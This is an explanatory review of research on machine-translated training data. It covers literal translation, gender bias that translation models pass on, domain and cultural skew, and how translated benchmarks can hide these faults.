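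*Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News* (Kong and Macken, 2025) also found that language models' translations of English news into Chinese had a more varied vocabulary than those of dedicated neural systems. Language models specialised for translation had less variety than general ones. An automatic classifier could still distinguish original Chinese from the translations of both language models and dedicated systems almost perfectly.

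Literalness varies between language models too. On Marmonier and colleagues' index, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 0.594, fairly close to the human score of 0.582. The Qwen3 models scored between 0.611 and 0.623, about the same as NLLB with beam search. A developer therefore can't assume replacing a dedicated translation model with a language model will make the training data less literal.

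The gap in vocabulary looks much larger across whole corpora. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) compared equal-sized samples of native English web text and FineTranslations, a dataset of web pages that Gemma 3 27B translated into English. The native sample had 835,517 different words, while the samples translated from 24 languages ranged from 350,870 (Kinyarwanda) to 611,377 (Javanese). Unlike the European Parliament experiments, this comparison doesn't hold the content constant, so some of the gap may arise because Kinyarwanda websites, for example, cover different subjects from English ones.

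Kunz also trained small English models on these texts, and none of the models trained on translations predicted native text as well as the one trained on native English. With ten times as much text as in the vocabulary comparison, the native-data model had a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages, while the best translated-data model, whose text came from Swedish, had 21.0. The native-data model had an advantage because its training text came from the same collection as the test pages. On a grammar test, the native-data model scored 75.4% and the Swedish-source model scored 74.4%.

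Models trained on the smaller samples of translations generally predicted native English better when their training text was more varied. The correlation between type-token ratio and perplexity on web pages was −0.51. The translator's accuracy in each source language was a stronger predictor, at −0.79. Variety seems to matter for a downstream model, but these correlations can't show how much of the harm comes from losing it.

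### How fine-tuning teaches literal translation

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigated why language models often translate unnaturally even though they are pretrained on huge amounts of native text. Five models, some with several prompts, translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, producing 2,700 translations. Three expert translators marked every unnatural passage, such as "gain more quality of life" for a German phrase that an English writer would render as "improve the quality of life".

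Li and colleagues counted a document as seriously affected if the marked passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones met that threshold. For Chinese, the rate ranged from 36.0% for ALMA-13B, a model specialised for translation, to 76.0% for the general model Mistral-7B. ALMA's low rate is consistent with Kong and Macken's finding about specialised models, since a text can sound natural and still have a limited vocabulary.

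Asking GPT-4 to polish its own translation reliably helped, unlike asking it for a natural style. In one comparison, polishing cut the share of seriously affected documents from 43% to 25%. The model could evidently write more natural text than it produced when asked to translate.

Li and colleagues suspected supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on example translations. They had the experts mark 500 sampled pairs from ALMA's training set, which came from standard translation tests. By the same 20% threshold, 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs were seriously affected. ALMA-13B's rate for Chinese documents, 36.0%, is close to the English–Chinese figure. Whole documents and single training examples aren't directly comparable, but ALMA appears to have copied the literal style in its training data without amplifying it.

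To test the cause, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three versions of about 31,600 sentence pairs: one with the original reference translations, one with new translations by GPT-4, and one with the original references polished by GPT-4. The experts ranked the resulting models' translations from 1 (most natural) to 3. The perplexities in the table come from separate sentence tests (lower means more predictable).

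| References used in fine-tuning | Rank, into Chinese | Rank, into English | Perplexity, into Chinese | Perplexity, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 | 103.3 | 84.2 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 104.9 | 88.1 |
| Polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 90.0 | 72.7 |

When trained on the original references, the model wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", a word-for-word rendering of a German verb, but when trained on references polished by GPT-4, it wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity". Training on new translations by GPT-4 helped much less than training on the polished references, so the improvement did not come simply from imitating a stronger model. Quality-estimation scores also rose slightly with the polished references, and both quality and perplexity improved in four more languages.

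Li and colleagues also tried removing unnatural references. Dropping the 20% with the highest perplexity improved both naturalness and estimated quality. Naturalness continued to improve with up to 40% removed, but removing more made both worse.

Low perplexity is an imperfect sign of natural writing, because common wording also lowers it. In Edunov and colleagues' back-translation experiment, beam-search English had a slightly lower perplexity than human-written English. The experts' rankings are better evidence that polishing made the translations sound more natural. But Li and colleagues did not measure how many different words the polished references used, so polishing may have replaced literal phrases with a narrower set of stock ones.

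Models may also polish the wrong sentences. When Marmonier and colleagues had language models edit human translations, the models changed 87% to 99% of them. The models were slightly less likely to change the more literal drafts, whereas human editors were slightly more likely to change them. Most of the models' edits still made the text less literal, which is consistent with the improvement from polished references, but some of the drafts they rewrote were already idiomatic.

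## Does gender bias pass from a translation model to the models trained on its output?

Many studies show that translation systems overuse masculine forms and follow stereotypes. In the European Parliament experiment, for example, the Transformer's French used *présidente* less than half as often as the original French did. Hardly any studies have measured whether models trained on such translations become more biased, though there are good reasons to expect it.

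### Why translation forces a choice

Hungarian uses the same pronoun, *ő*, for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to pick one. English marks gender mostly in pronouns, while Spanish also marks it in nouns, articles and adjectives, as in *el doctor* and *la doctora*. When the source text doesn't indicate gender, a translation system's choice depends on its training data.

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of bias in training data. Coverage bias means the data has too few examples of some forms, such as the French *enseignant-e*, which covers both male and female teachers. Social bias means the text reflects stereotypes about men and women.

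For *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into simple sentences, such as "he/she is an engineer", in 12 languages where such sentences don't have to specify gender. In April 2018, Google Translate's English versions used a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases and a female one in 11.8%. The rest had a neutral pronoun or none that the researchers could detect.

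The table compares four groups of jobs with the US workforce. The last column leaves out translations without "he" or "she".

| Jobs | Women in the workforce (%) | Female share of gendered pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1 | 36 |
| Education and libraries | 73.0 | 31 |
| Computing and mathematics | 25.5 | 6 |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0 | 12 |

Google Translate seems to have had a general preference for "he", which was weaker for some jobs than for others. "She" was more common in healthcare than in computing. Stereotypes alone don't explain these figures, because "he" outnumbered "she" even in healthcare support, where most workers are women. In construction, "she" made up a larger share of the pronouns than women did of the workers.

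The sentences had no right answer, and a comparison with the workforce can't show amplification in the strict sense.

### Sentences with a right answer

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested how systems translate when the source does reveal someone's gender. Their test, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences. Each mentions two people only by their roles and uses a pronoun for one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs *la doctora*. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. About half the sentences fit American job stereotypes and half go against them.

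A program finds the translation of each job title and checks its gender. Its answers agreed with those of native speakers 87% of the time, while the speakers agreed with one another 90% of the time.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two academic ones that together covered eight languages. Google Translate got the gender right in 63.6% of the French translations, 53.1% of the Spanish and 39.6% of the Italian. The best score for any system was Microsoft's 74.1% for German. All the systems did better on sentences that fitted gender stereotypes, by 21 points for Google's Spanish translations.

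Adding "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's raised Google's accuracy at translating gender into Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%. A stereotyped adjective sometimes led the system to the correct gender when the pronoun alone had not.

By then, Google sometimes let users choose between a masculine and a feminine translation. That helps a person using the translator directly, but nobody makes that choice when a pipeline translates millions of pages.

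WinoMT's sentences are artificial, which might exaggerate the problem. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (2021) ran a similar test on naturally occurring sentences. Three open models, including OPUS-MT, still did 12 to 24 points better on stereotypical roles in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish and Hebrew.

Better translation systems make fewer gender errors, but they still rely on stereotypes. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) ran the WinoMT gender-bias test on that year's competition entries for Czech, German, Polish and Russian. Gender accuracy tended to rise with BLEU (correlation 0.66). The most accurate system, a Czech model trained on whole documents, got 83.6% right, but it did 22.7 points better on stereotypical roles than on the others. For Polish job titles with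 no common feminine form, such as "mechanic", the systems correctly marked a woman as female in only 1.5% of translations.

### Language-model translators

Language models have not eliminated gender bias in translation. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used WinoMT to compare dedicated translation models with 7-billion-parameter language models for English to Italian. They also counted how often a model translated both sentences correctly in pairs where the only difference was "he" or "she". A model that always uses the stereotypical gender gets half of the single sentences right but none of the pairs.

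The last column of the table shows the share of gendered translations that were masculine when the pronouns were replaced with "they". Only the language models were tested this way. All the figures are percentages.

| Model | Men correct | Women correct | Both sentences in a pair correct | Masculine with no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | – |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | – |
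| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

TowerBase is Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual and parallel text, which did not improve its gender accuracy. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks, and it gave the correct gender for more than twice as many of the women. It did worse on men, partly because the checking program more often failed to find a gender in its output, which counts as an error. Across all sentences, including neutral ones, TowerInstruct scored 58.6% and NLLB-200 scored 57.0%.

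OPUS-MT and NLLB-200 had low scores for women, and Idahl et al. and Wang et al. used models from these families to make pretraining data. The resulting corpora probably contain many doctors and mechanics who were women in the English text but became men in the translation.

The language models in this comparison are small and fairly old. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested 15 systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. The systems translated 1,827 sentences about people at work from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. All 15 systems favoured masculine forms.

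Murillo and colleagues also compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country. For Spanish, the correlation between each job's gender balance and that of its translations was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for NLLB-200, 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for the smallest Llama model. So a recent general model may reflect the workforce no better than an older model built for translation.

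The largest distortion was for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women. The systems used masculine forms for them over 20 times as often as expected from the employment figures. Nurse was the only job translated mainly with feminine forms in several systems.

Spanish and French conventionally use the masculine for a person whose gender is unknown, so many of these translations are not errors in the same sense as wrong answers on WinoMT, and some people would not call them biased. But a model trained on them never receives the gender-neutral Basque source, so it cannot distinguish a conventional masculine from a reference to a man.

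The problem was much smaller in translation into Basque. Murillo and colleagues translated masculine and feminine versions of the same Spanish and English sentences, and most differences in quality between the two were not statistically significant.

### Faster and smaller systems

Developers who translate billions of sentences have a strong reason to use fast models. But Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) found that common ways of speeding up translation harm gender accuracy more than the usual quality score suggests (*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*).

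Their test sentences are simpler than WinoMT's and make gender unambiguous, as in "That physician is a funny lady!" They combined several changes to the model, including greedy search, a less compute-intensive attention mechanism (the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another), fewer decoder layers, and 8-bit quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

| Measure | Spanish, original | Spanish, fastest | German, original | German, fastest |
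|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation time (seconds) | 3,663 | 680 | 3,653 | 733 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Correct gender, stereotypical jobs (%) | 80.9 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| Correct gender, non-stereotypical jobs (%) | 44.2 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 23.3 |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs (%) | 41.7 | 29.5 | 31.6 | 14.8 |

For German, BLEU fell by 9%, while accuracy fell by 41% on non-stereotypical jobs and 10% on stereotypical ones. Comparing the two accuracy figures is fairer than comparing either with BLEU, which uses a different scale. The larger drop on non-stereotypical jobs means that the faster model relied more heavily on stereotypes.

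Some changes did more harm than others. Greedy search alone barely affected accuracy on non-stereotypical jobs, which fell from 39.7% to 39.2% in German, probably because greedy search and beam search both favour probable wording. The less computationally demanding attention mechanism alone cut that accuracy to 33.0%, but it lowered German BLEU by just 0.1, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have had no reason to reject it.

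Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, studied ways of making a model smaller. They used M2M-100, a Meta model with 12 billion parameters that covers 100 languages. To measure bias, they compared its scores on men (*m*) and women (*f*) in WinoMT, averaged over ten languages:

gender gap = (m − f) / (m + f)

The gap was 17.4% for the original model. Mohammadshahi and colleagues then pruned the model, which means they set some of its weights to zero. The gap widened to 21.7% when they removed 30% of the weights and to 29.0% when they removed 45%, while average translation scores fell by 6.6% and 32.6% respectively. Developers often retrain a model after pruning it, which might have repaired some of the damage, but the researchers did not do so.

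Quantization reduced the model to a quarter of its size and widened the gap only slightly, to 18.2%. In Renduchintala and colleagues' German experiment, quantization alone did more harm, cutting accuracy on non-stereotypical jobs from 39.7% to 33.2%. The loss of precision may do less harm to a model with 12 billion parameters.

The milder pruning also reduced translation quality most in languages with the least training data, where developers are most likely to need translated data.

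### Do translation models copy the gender counts in their training data?

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, found that how often a word's masculine and feminine forms appear in the training data does not explain which form a model writes when it translates English speech into Spanish, French or Italian text. They chose older models trained on a single public dataset so that they could count the word forms in it.

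The study examined how the models translated people's statements about themselves. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but in Italian a man says *diventato* and a woman says *diventata*. On average, masculine forms made up 68% to 71% of the uses of such words in the training data.

Of the feminine forms the main model wrote, 88% in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian were less common in the data than the masculine form of the same word, so the model was not simply following the counts. Its masculine forms were mostly the more common ones, as expected from the overall skew in the data.

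This is a real objection to explaining bias by word counts alone. It also applies to the amplification formula in the previous section, which treats each choice separately. It suggests that balancing the two forms of each word in the training data may not be enough to remove the bias.

However, these models had the speaker's voice as evidence, which a text translator lacks. A woman's voice is a reason to write *diventata* even if the word is rare, and the main model got 77% to 81% of the feminine terms right. When Conti and colleagues masked parts of the recordings to see what changed the chosen gender, the most important part was often the word "I", which gives no clue to the speaker's gender in a text.

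Tests without any information from the audio, which are closer to translating an ambiguous text, showed that both the main model and a second group of models had learned an overall preference for masculine forms. The main model strengthened the preference in its training data, giving masculine forms 74% to 81% of the probability, more than their share of that data. The second group gave them 63% to 64%, slightly less than their share.

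A translation model that generally prefers masculine forms could do more damage to a training corpus than one that copies how often each word is masculine or feminine in its own training data. If housekeepers were mostly feminine in that data, copying would keep most of them feminine, whereas a general preference can make them masculine, as in many of the translations from Basque.

### Do downstream models inherit the bias?

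The closest direct test comes from distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's translations. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 model to translate English text, then trained 65-million-parameter students on either one or ten translations of each sentence.

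The students were tested on WinoMT with a method that needs no grammar checker. Each student translated sentences such as "The CEO bought a car because she is rich". NLLB-200 then calculated how probable the translation would be if the English had said "the female CEO" and if it had said "the male CEO". Higher scores in the table mean that translations matched the correct gender more often.

| Model | Swahili | Igbo |
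|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| Student, one beam-search translation | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Student, ten beam-search translations | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Student, ten sampled translations | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The students scored lower than their teacher, but training them on ten translations recovered some of the loss. Most of that recovery came from having more translations, since ten from beam search worked almost as well as ten from sampling.

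The lower scores are weak evidence of amplified gender bias, which is how Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues interpret them. The students were a twentieth of the teacher's size and might have done worse whatever they had trained on, and no student was trained on human translations for comparison. A bigger problem is that Swahili and Igbo pronouns don't show gender, which is why Prates and colleagues included Swahili in their own study. A good translation into either language often doesn't show whether the CEO is a woman, so scores near 50 may mean only that there was little gender to detect.

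A limited search found no experiment that trained a classifier, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) or a language model once on translated text and once on native text, then compared the gender bias of the two versions. The evidence that these models inherit gender bias from translation models is therefore indirect.

The evidence that language models pick up gender bias from machine-translated training text is fairly good. They learn to predict the next word, so they should learn which gender usually follows "the doctor" in that text. Conti and colleagues' models learned a masculine preference from their training text and kept it when the audio was removed. Idahl and colleagues' language models picked up some of their translation system's clumsiness, and there is no obvious reason gender bias would be different.

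The size of the effect depends on how developers use the translations. Adding native text dilutes the skew, and back-translation largely avoids it because the model learns to produce native text. A classifier that sorts reviews by product may hardly use gender, but one that screens job applications could do real harm.

A direct test could start with native Spanish text that professionals have translated into English. Researchers would machine-translate the English back into Spanish, giving them two Spanish texts about the same people and events. They would make a third version by correcting only the gendered words in the machine translation to match the original. They would then train identical language models on each version, several times, and have the models complete sentences about people at work.

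Suppose the results for doctors looked like this (the figures are invented):

| Training text | Women among doctors in the text (%) | Women among doctors in the model's output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Spanish | 40 | 38 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 25 | 15 |

The outputs differ by 23 points. The training texts already differed by 15, so the model would have inherited 15 points from the translation and added the other 8 itself. If the model trained on the corrected version also wrote about 38%, the gendered words would have caused the difference, rather than some other feature of translated text. Researchers could also train classifiers on the same versions to identify people's jobs from short biographies, then compare the error rates for women and men.

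A smaller first step would be to test the models that Idahl and colleagues have already trained on native text and on OPUS-MT translations. The two corpora cover different subjects, so a gap between the models would not prove that translation caused it, but the test would show whether the full experiment is worth running.

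## How do the topics, register and culture of the source carry over?

Besides gender patterns, a downstream model can pick up the subjects, level of formality (register) and cultural setting of translated text, none of which speakers of the new language chose. Even a perfect translation would preserve the source corpus's selection of subjects. The translation system adds a second skew, since it works best on the kinds of text it learned from and makes other kinds more like them.

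### Translators outside their usual subjects

People mostly translate text when an institution needs it, so human-translated sentence pairs come largely from parliaments, legal texts, film subtitles and scripture. In the proceedings of the European Parliament, "discharge" means members' approval of how the Commission handled the budget, and the Spanish term is *aprobación de la gestión*. In a hospital note that reads "The doctor recommends discharge", the correct Spanish term is *el alta*, but a system trained on those proceedings may well use the parliamentary term instead.

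Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how badly systems translate kinds of text they weren't trained on. They trained five German-to-English systems on one kind of text each and a sixth on all five kinds, then tested every system on each kind. The table gives BLEU scores for the neural systems.

| Trained on | Law | Medicine | Software | Koran | Subtitles |
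|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Software | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

The German subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* means "Look around you." The system trained on software text translated it as "Switches to paused," and the one trained on the Koran as "Take heed of your own souls." The older phrase-based systems usually lost less quality outside their field, and their errors were easier to see. The medical one, for example, wrote "Schaue by dich around." A filter can catch stray German words, but "Take heed of your own souls" is good English, so finding the error requires comparing it with the original.

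The last row of the table is more encouraging, because the system trained on everything beat the specialized systems in medicine, the Koran and subtitles, and came within a point of the one for law. It did clearly worse only in software. Mismatch should therefore be a smaller problem for languages with plenty of varied translations than for those whose only translations are scripture.

That is the usual situation for small languages. According to Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026), in *Context Volume Drives Performance*, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament by August 2025, but only 776 had a complete Old Testament. Their experiment used Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers. They fine-tuned a small NLLB-200 model on the New Testament and had it translate the first 500 verses of Genesis from English.

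Genesis is fairly close in subject to the Gospels, but the share of English words missing from the model's Dhao training data rose from 8.1% to 25.9%. The model's score on chrF++, which measures overlapping characters and words, fell from 36.2 on New Testament verses to 27.1 on Genesis, and its score on a version of BLEU that counts word pieces fell from 25.2 to 7.7. In the Tower of Babel story, the model wrote "King David", who appears often in the New Testament text, where the English has "the Lord". The failure that Koehn and Knowles described in 2017 still occurs in a model pretrained on 200 languages. Setiawan and colleagues recovered most of the chrF++ loss by having a general language model correct the drafts using retrieved examples and a dictionary.

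Everyday language is a harder test than Genesis for systems trained on religious text. In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) trained systems from scratch to translate between Guinea-Bissau Creole and English or Portuguese, using about 36,000 sentences from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine. The systems averaged 4.2 BLEU on dictionary examples such as "My grandfather suffered a heart attack".

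Rowe and colleagues raised the BLEU score by 4.0 to 6.7 points by adding 300 to 600 sentences from the same dictionary, with the larger gains when they repeated those sentences in training. But a native speaker who rated samples of the translations saw hardly any improvement. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both versions were too poor for the difference to show. The systems may also have learned the dictionary's short, simple style from the extra sentences, which would raise BLEU whether or not the meaning was right.

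### What a quality filter selects

The source corpus often leans towards quite different subjects. FineWeb-Edu, which Wang and colleagues translated for TransWebEdu, contains pages that a classifier scored as educational. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 web pages explain school subjects and the other 900 cover shopping, family life, sport and gossip. If the classifier passes half of the first group and 4% of the second, it keeps 50 explanatory pages and 36 others. In general, if a subject has a share *p* of the pages and passes at rate *a*, while everything else passes at rate *b*:

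share after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In this example, the share of explanatory pages rises from 10% to 58%. The pass rates are invented, but together they keep 8.6% of the pages, about the proportion of text that FineWeb-Edu keeps. A filter like this removes junk, as its developers intend, but it also removes a good deal of competent writing about ordinary life because that writing doesn't resemble a lesson.

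Idahl and colleagues' search for documents resembling test questions fits this pattern. Their filtered corpus had a large advantage over native text on hard science questions but only a slight one on everyday scenes.

Filtering also changes register, and translation can turn that change into a shortage of certain grammatical forms. English uses "call me" with both a friend and a bank manager, but Spanish uses *llámame* with the friend and *llámeme* with the manager. Educational prose seldom addresses a friend, so a Spanish corpus translated from it will contain few familiar forms, even though the English original isn't missing any forms. When a page does contain "call me", a translation system trained on parliamentary speeches will probably choose *llámeme*, which makes the familiar forms even rarer.

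A filter can also select good text that the translation system is poorly equipped to handle. If a developer translates science pages with a system whose training data in a language was mainly scripture, nearly every page is outside the system's field.

### One English sample in many languages

A multi-way parallel corpus contains the same text in three or more languages. Idahl and colleagues translated about 155 million English documents to produce as many as 5.6 billion new ones, but the translations cover no more subjects than the originals.

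When one corpus is translated into several languages, every version has the same gaps. This doesn't affect a model built only for Danish, since the Danish version has those gaps whether or not a Maltese one exists. It does matter for multilingual models, which can sometimes learn a fact in one language and use it in another. Suppose a web corpus has a 30% chance of missing some subject, such as how to register a birth in a rural district. If developers collect corpora in three languages independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they translate one corpus into all three languages, the chance stays at 30%, because the copies can't fill one another's gaps. Real web corpora overlap, so the advantage of collecting separately is smaller than these figures suggest.

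Google's SMOL dataset (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) has the same design on a much smaller scale. It contains professional translations of English text into 123 low-resource languages. The English text consists of 863 sentences, chosen to cover common words, and 584 short documents written by a language model. Starting from English made the quality easier to control, but Caswell and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out culturally specific subjects. In one document, two drivers quarrel over a turn signal until one announces that he is Ernest Hemingway, and the Nigerian Pidgin translation keeps the reference to Hemingway.

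Google also warns users that multi-way parallel data can be dangerous in training, because of repetition rather than shared gaps. Caswell and colleagues first fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate both into and out of English. In the into-English examples, the inputs were in 115 languages, but the English outputs were the same few sentences for every language. One pass through the data therefore trained the model on each English sentence about 115 times. The model memorised these sentences, and its translations got worse in every language pair.

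When they trained only from English into the other languages, the output was different each time and scores rose, by about 4 chrF points for the best mixture. They suspect that repeating the same input also does some harm, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

This warning applies less directly to translated pretraining text, where a model sees each document once per language and in different words. TransWebLLM trained on the same pages in ten languages and still learned from them. But nobody has compared it with a model trained on ten separate samples, so the repeated content may have hurt it somewhat. A developer could reduce both problems by translating a different sample of English into each language. The languages would then share only the gaps in the English web as a whole.

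### Names, places and assumptions

English web text leaves out some of how people live elsewhere, and translating it doesn't add what is missing. A faultless Spanish translation of "The doctor told her to call 911 if the fever passed 103" would still follow American conventions. In Spain the emergency number is 112, and thermometers show Celsius, in which 103 is an impossible body temperature. A human translator working for Spanish readers might adapt both numbers, but a pipeline that scores translations for faithfulness would probably mark the adaptation as an error.

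Cultural anchoring means that a translated text keeps the names, places, institutions and assumptions of the original. Kunz lists it as a limitation of translated corpora, though her experiments didn't measure it. Better translation software can't remove it, because it isn't a translation error.

*MSQA* (2026), a test made of factual questions written natively in several languages, gives some idea of how much local knowledge is missing from English text. A search for English evidence that directly answered the 913 non-English questions succeeded for only 43 of them (4.7%). The questions were meant to be local and a search can miss things, so this isn't an estimate for knowledge in general. But translating more English text into Thai, for example, won't supply an answer that exists only in Thai.

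The best-known measurements of cultural skew come from Arabic. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected about 20,000 names, foods, drinks, places and other items that they could class as Arab or Western. They also took sentences from social media and blanked out the item each one mentioned. For each blank, they compared every Western item with every Arab item:

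bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the model finds the Western item more likely) / (all pairs)

Suppose someone writes that their Arab cooking will put the world right and that today they made [blank]. Two Arab dishes and two Western ones make four pairs of one Arab and one Western dish. If a model rates lasagne above both Arab dishes and a burger below both, the Western dish ranks higher in two of the four pairs, so the model scores 50. A model that took the context into account would score close to 0.

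The tested models averaged roughly 40 to 60 on sentences with an Arab setting, about the same as on sentences with no cultural clue. A score of 50 means no overall preference, so the problem is more that the setting hardly influenced the models than that they always chose Western items. Models trained only on Arabic also scored high, though most multilingual ones scored higher. In stories the models wrote, characters with Arab names were more often poor and traditional.

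Naous and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training text. They built simple word-sequence models from six Arabic corpora and scored each one the same way. Arabic Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality text, was the most Western, followed by international news and general web pages, while local news and tweets were the least Western. They attribute Wikipedia's score to its many articles on Western subjects, and suggest that machine translation might explain the score for web pages, though they didn't test this. News agencies and encyclopedia editors also write about the West in Arabic, so a Western skew doesn't prove that a text is translated.

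The rewritten requests in *The Art of Asking* come closer to isolating the effect of translation. In one version, a language model adapted them to the culture of the new language. This improved results by 7% on culturally sensitive questions in Global-MMLU, but by only 2% on culturally neutral ones. The difference suggests that the rewriting did more than make the language more natural, which should have helped similarly on both kinds of question.

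However, Global-MMLU is itself a translated test, and its culturally sensitive questions aren't necessarily about the culture of the language they are in. The adapted requests also raised scores by 3.8% on INCLUDE, a test written by native speakers. Together with the Norwegian and Indonesian results, this is reasonable evidence that translated data leaves out local knowledge. An ideal experiment would match native and translated texts for subject and quality, then vary only the cultural setting.

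### Is native web text any better?

The source's culture matters less for subjects that are much the same everywhere, such as photosynthesis, fractions, first aid and most computer programming. Adaptation brought only a small gain on culturally neutral questions, which suggests that the models had already learned most of what it could offer there from plain translations. Idahl and colleagues also cite studies of Basque and Indian languages in which translated pretraining text was competitive with native text on standard language tests. For a language with few textbooks online, translated ones could be very useful.

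Native web text also has faults. In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five large web collections. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half the lines were usable, and in 15, none were. Much of the "Hawaiian" in one collection was Twi, a language of Ghana.

These totals make native text look worse than it was, because three of the five collections contain sentence pairs for training translation systems. Separating the two kinds gives a different picture:

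| Kind of corpus | Corpora checked | Under half usable | None usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in one language | 99 | 20 | 7 |
| Sentence pairs | 106 | 67 | 8 |

One faulty sentence pair in the data that Kreutzer and colleagues audited matched "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson" with a Dutch sentence saying that the prime minister of the Netherlands is Mark Rutte. A translation system trained on such pairs may change facts as it translates. The researchers warn that such flaws can pass through the system into models trained on its output, whose developers may never find the cause. Across 21 languages, the estimated number of good sentences in the data had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data, compared with 0.66 for the total number of sentences.

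It also deliberately included the smallest corpora, and the volunteers checked whether lines were in the right language and correctly translated, but not their subject matter. *HPLT 3.0* has newer figures on subject matter. Its text is generally cleaner, but in up to 25 of its language datasets, many of them African, more than half the documents come from biblical websites. In the larger European languages, promotional text is about as common as news and other narrative, or more common. A translated educational corpus would at least add other kinds of text to a model's training data.

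How much a developer gains from translated text depends on the translation system. A system trained on varied French or Spanish text can translate a biology page well, but those languages already have plenty of biology pages. A language whose web text is mostly biblical has far more to gain, but the only available system may have learned the language from that same biblical text, and would then have only biblical vocabulary for explaining photosynthesis.

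## Do translated benchmarks hide the faults of translated training data?

Translated benchmarks hide some of the faults of translated training data. Many widely used multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, so a model trained on text translated from English is often tested on questions translated from English. Idahl and colleagues point out that such a test partly measures how well the model has absorbed the frame of reference that the training text and the test share. If the training text never covers how to register a birth in Denmark, the test probably won't cover it either, and the gap won't lower the model's score.

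Multiple-choice scoring also hides clumsy writing, because the model only has to pick an option. TransWebLLM could therefore lead on standard French benchmarks while doing worst of four models on French grammar and vocabulary. A multiple-choice test written by Danish authors would reveal the missing local knowledge but still not the clumsy writing.

### What the questions assume

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how far MMLU depends on particular cultures. MMLU is a popular English benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, and developers often machine-translate it. At least three annotators reviewed each of 2,850 questions in English, 50 from each subject. They noted whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. The study classed a question as "culturally sensitive" if at least half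 of its annotators marked the same requirement.

Of the sampled questions, 792 (28%) were sensitive. Among the sensitive questions with a single region label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those with a single culture label, 86.5% were Western and 4% were South Asian, the next largest group. A perfect Hindi translation of MMLU would still contain questions about American history and law. Every sampled question in the "moral scenarios" subject was sensitive, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

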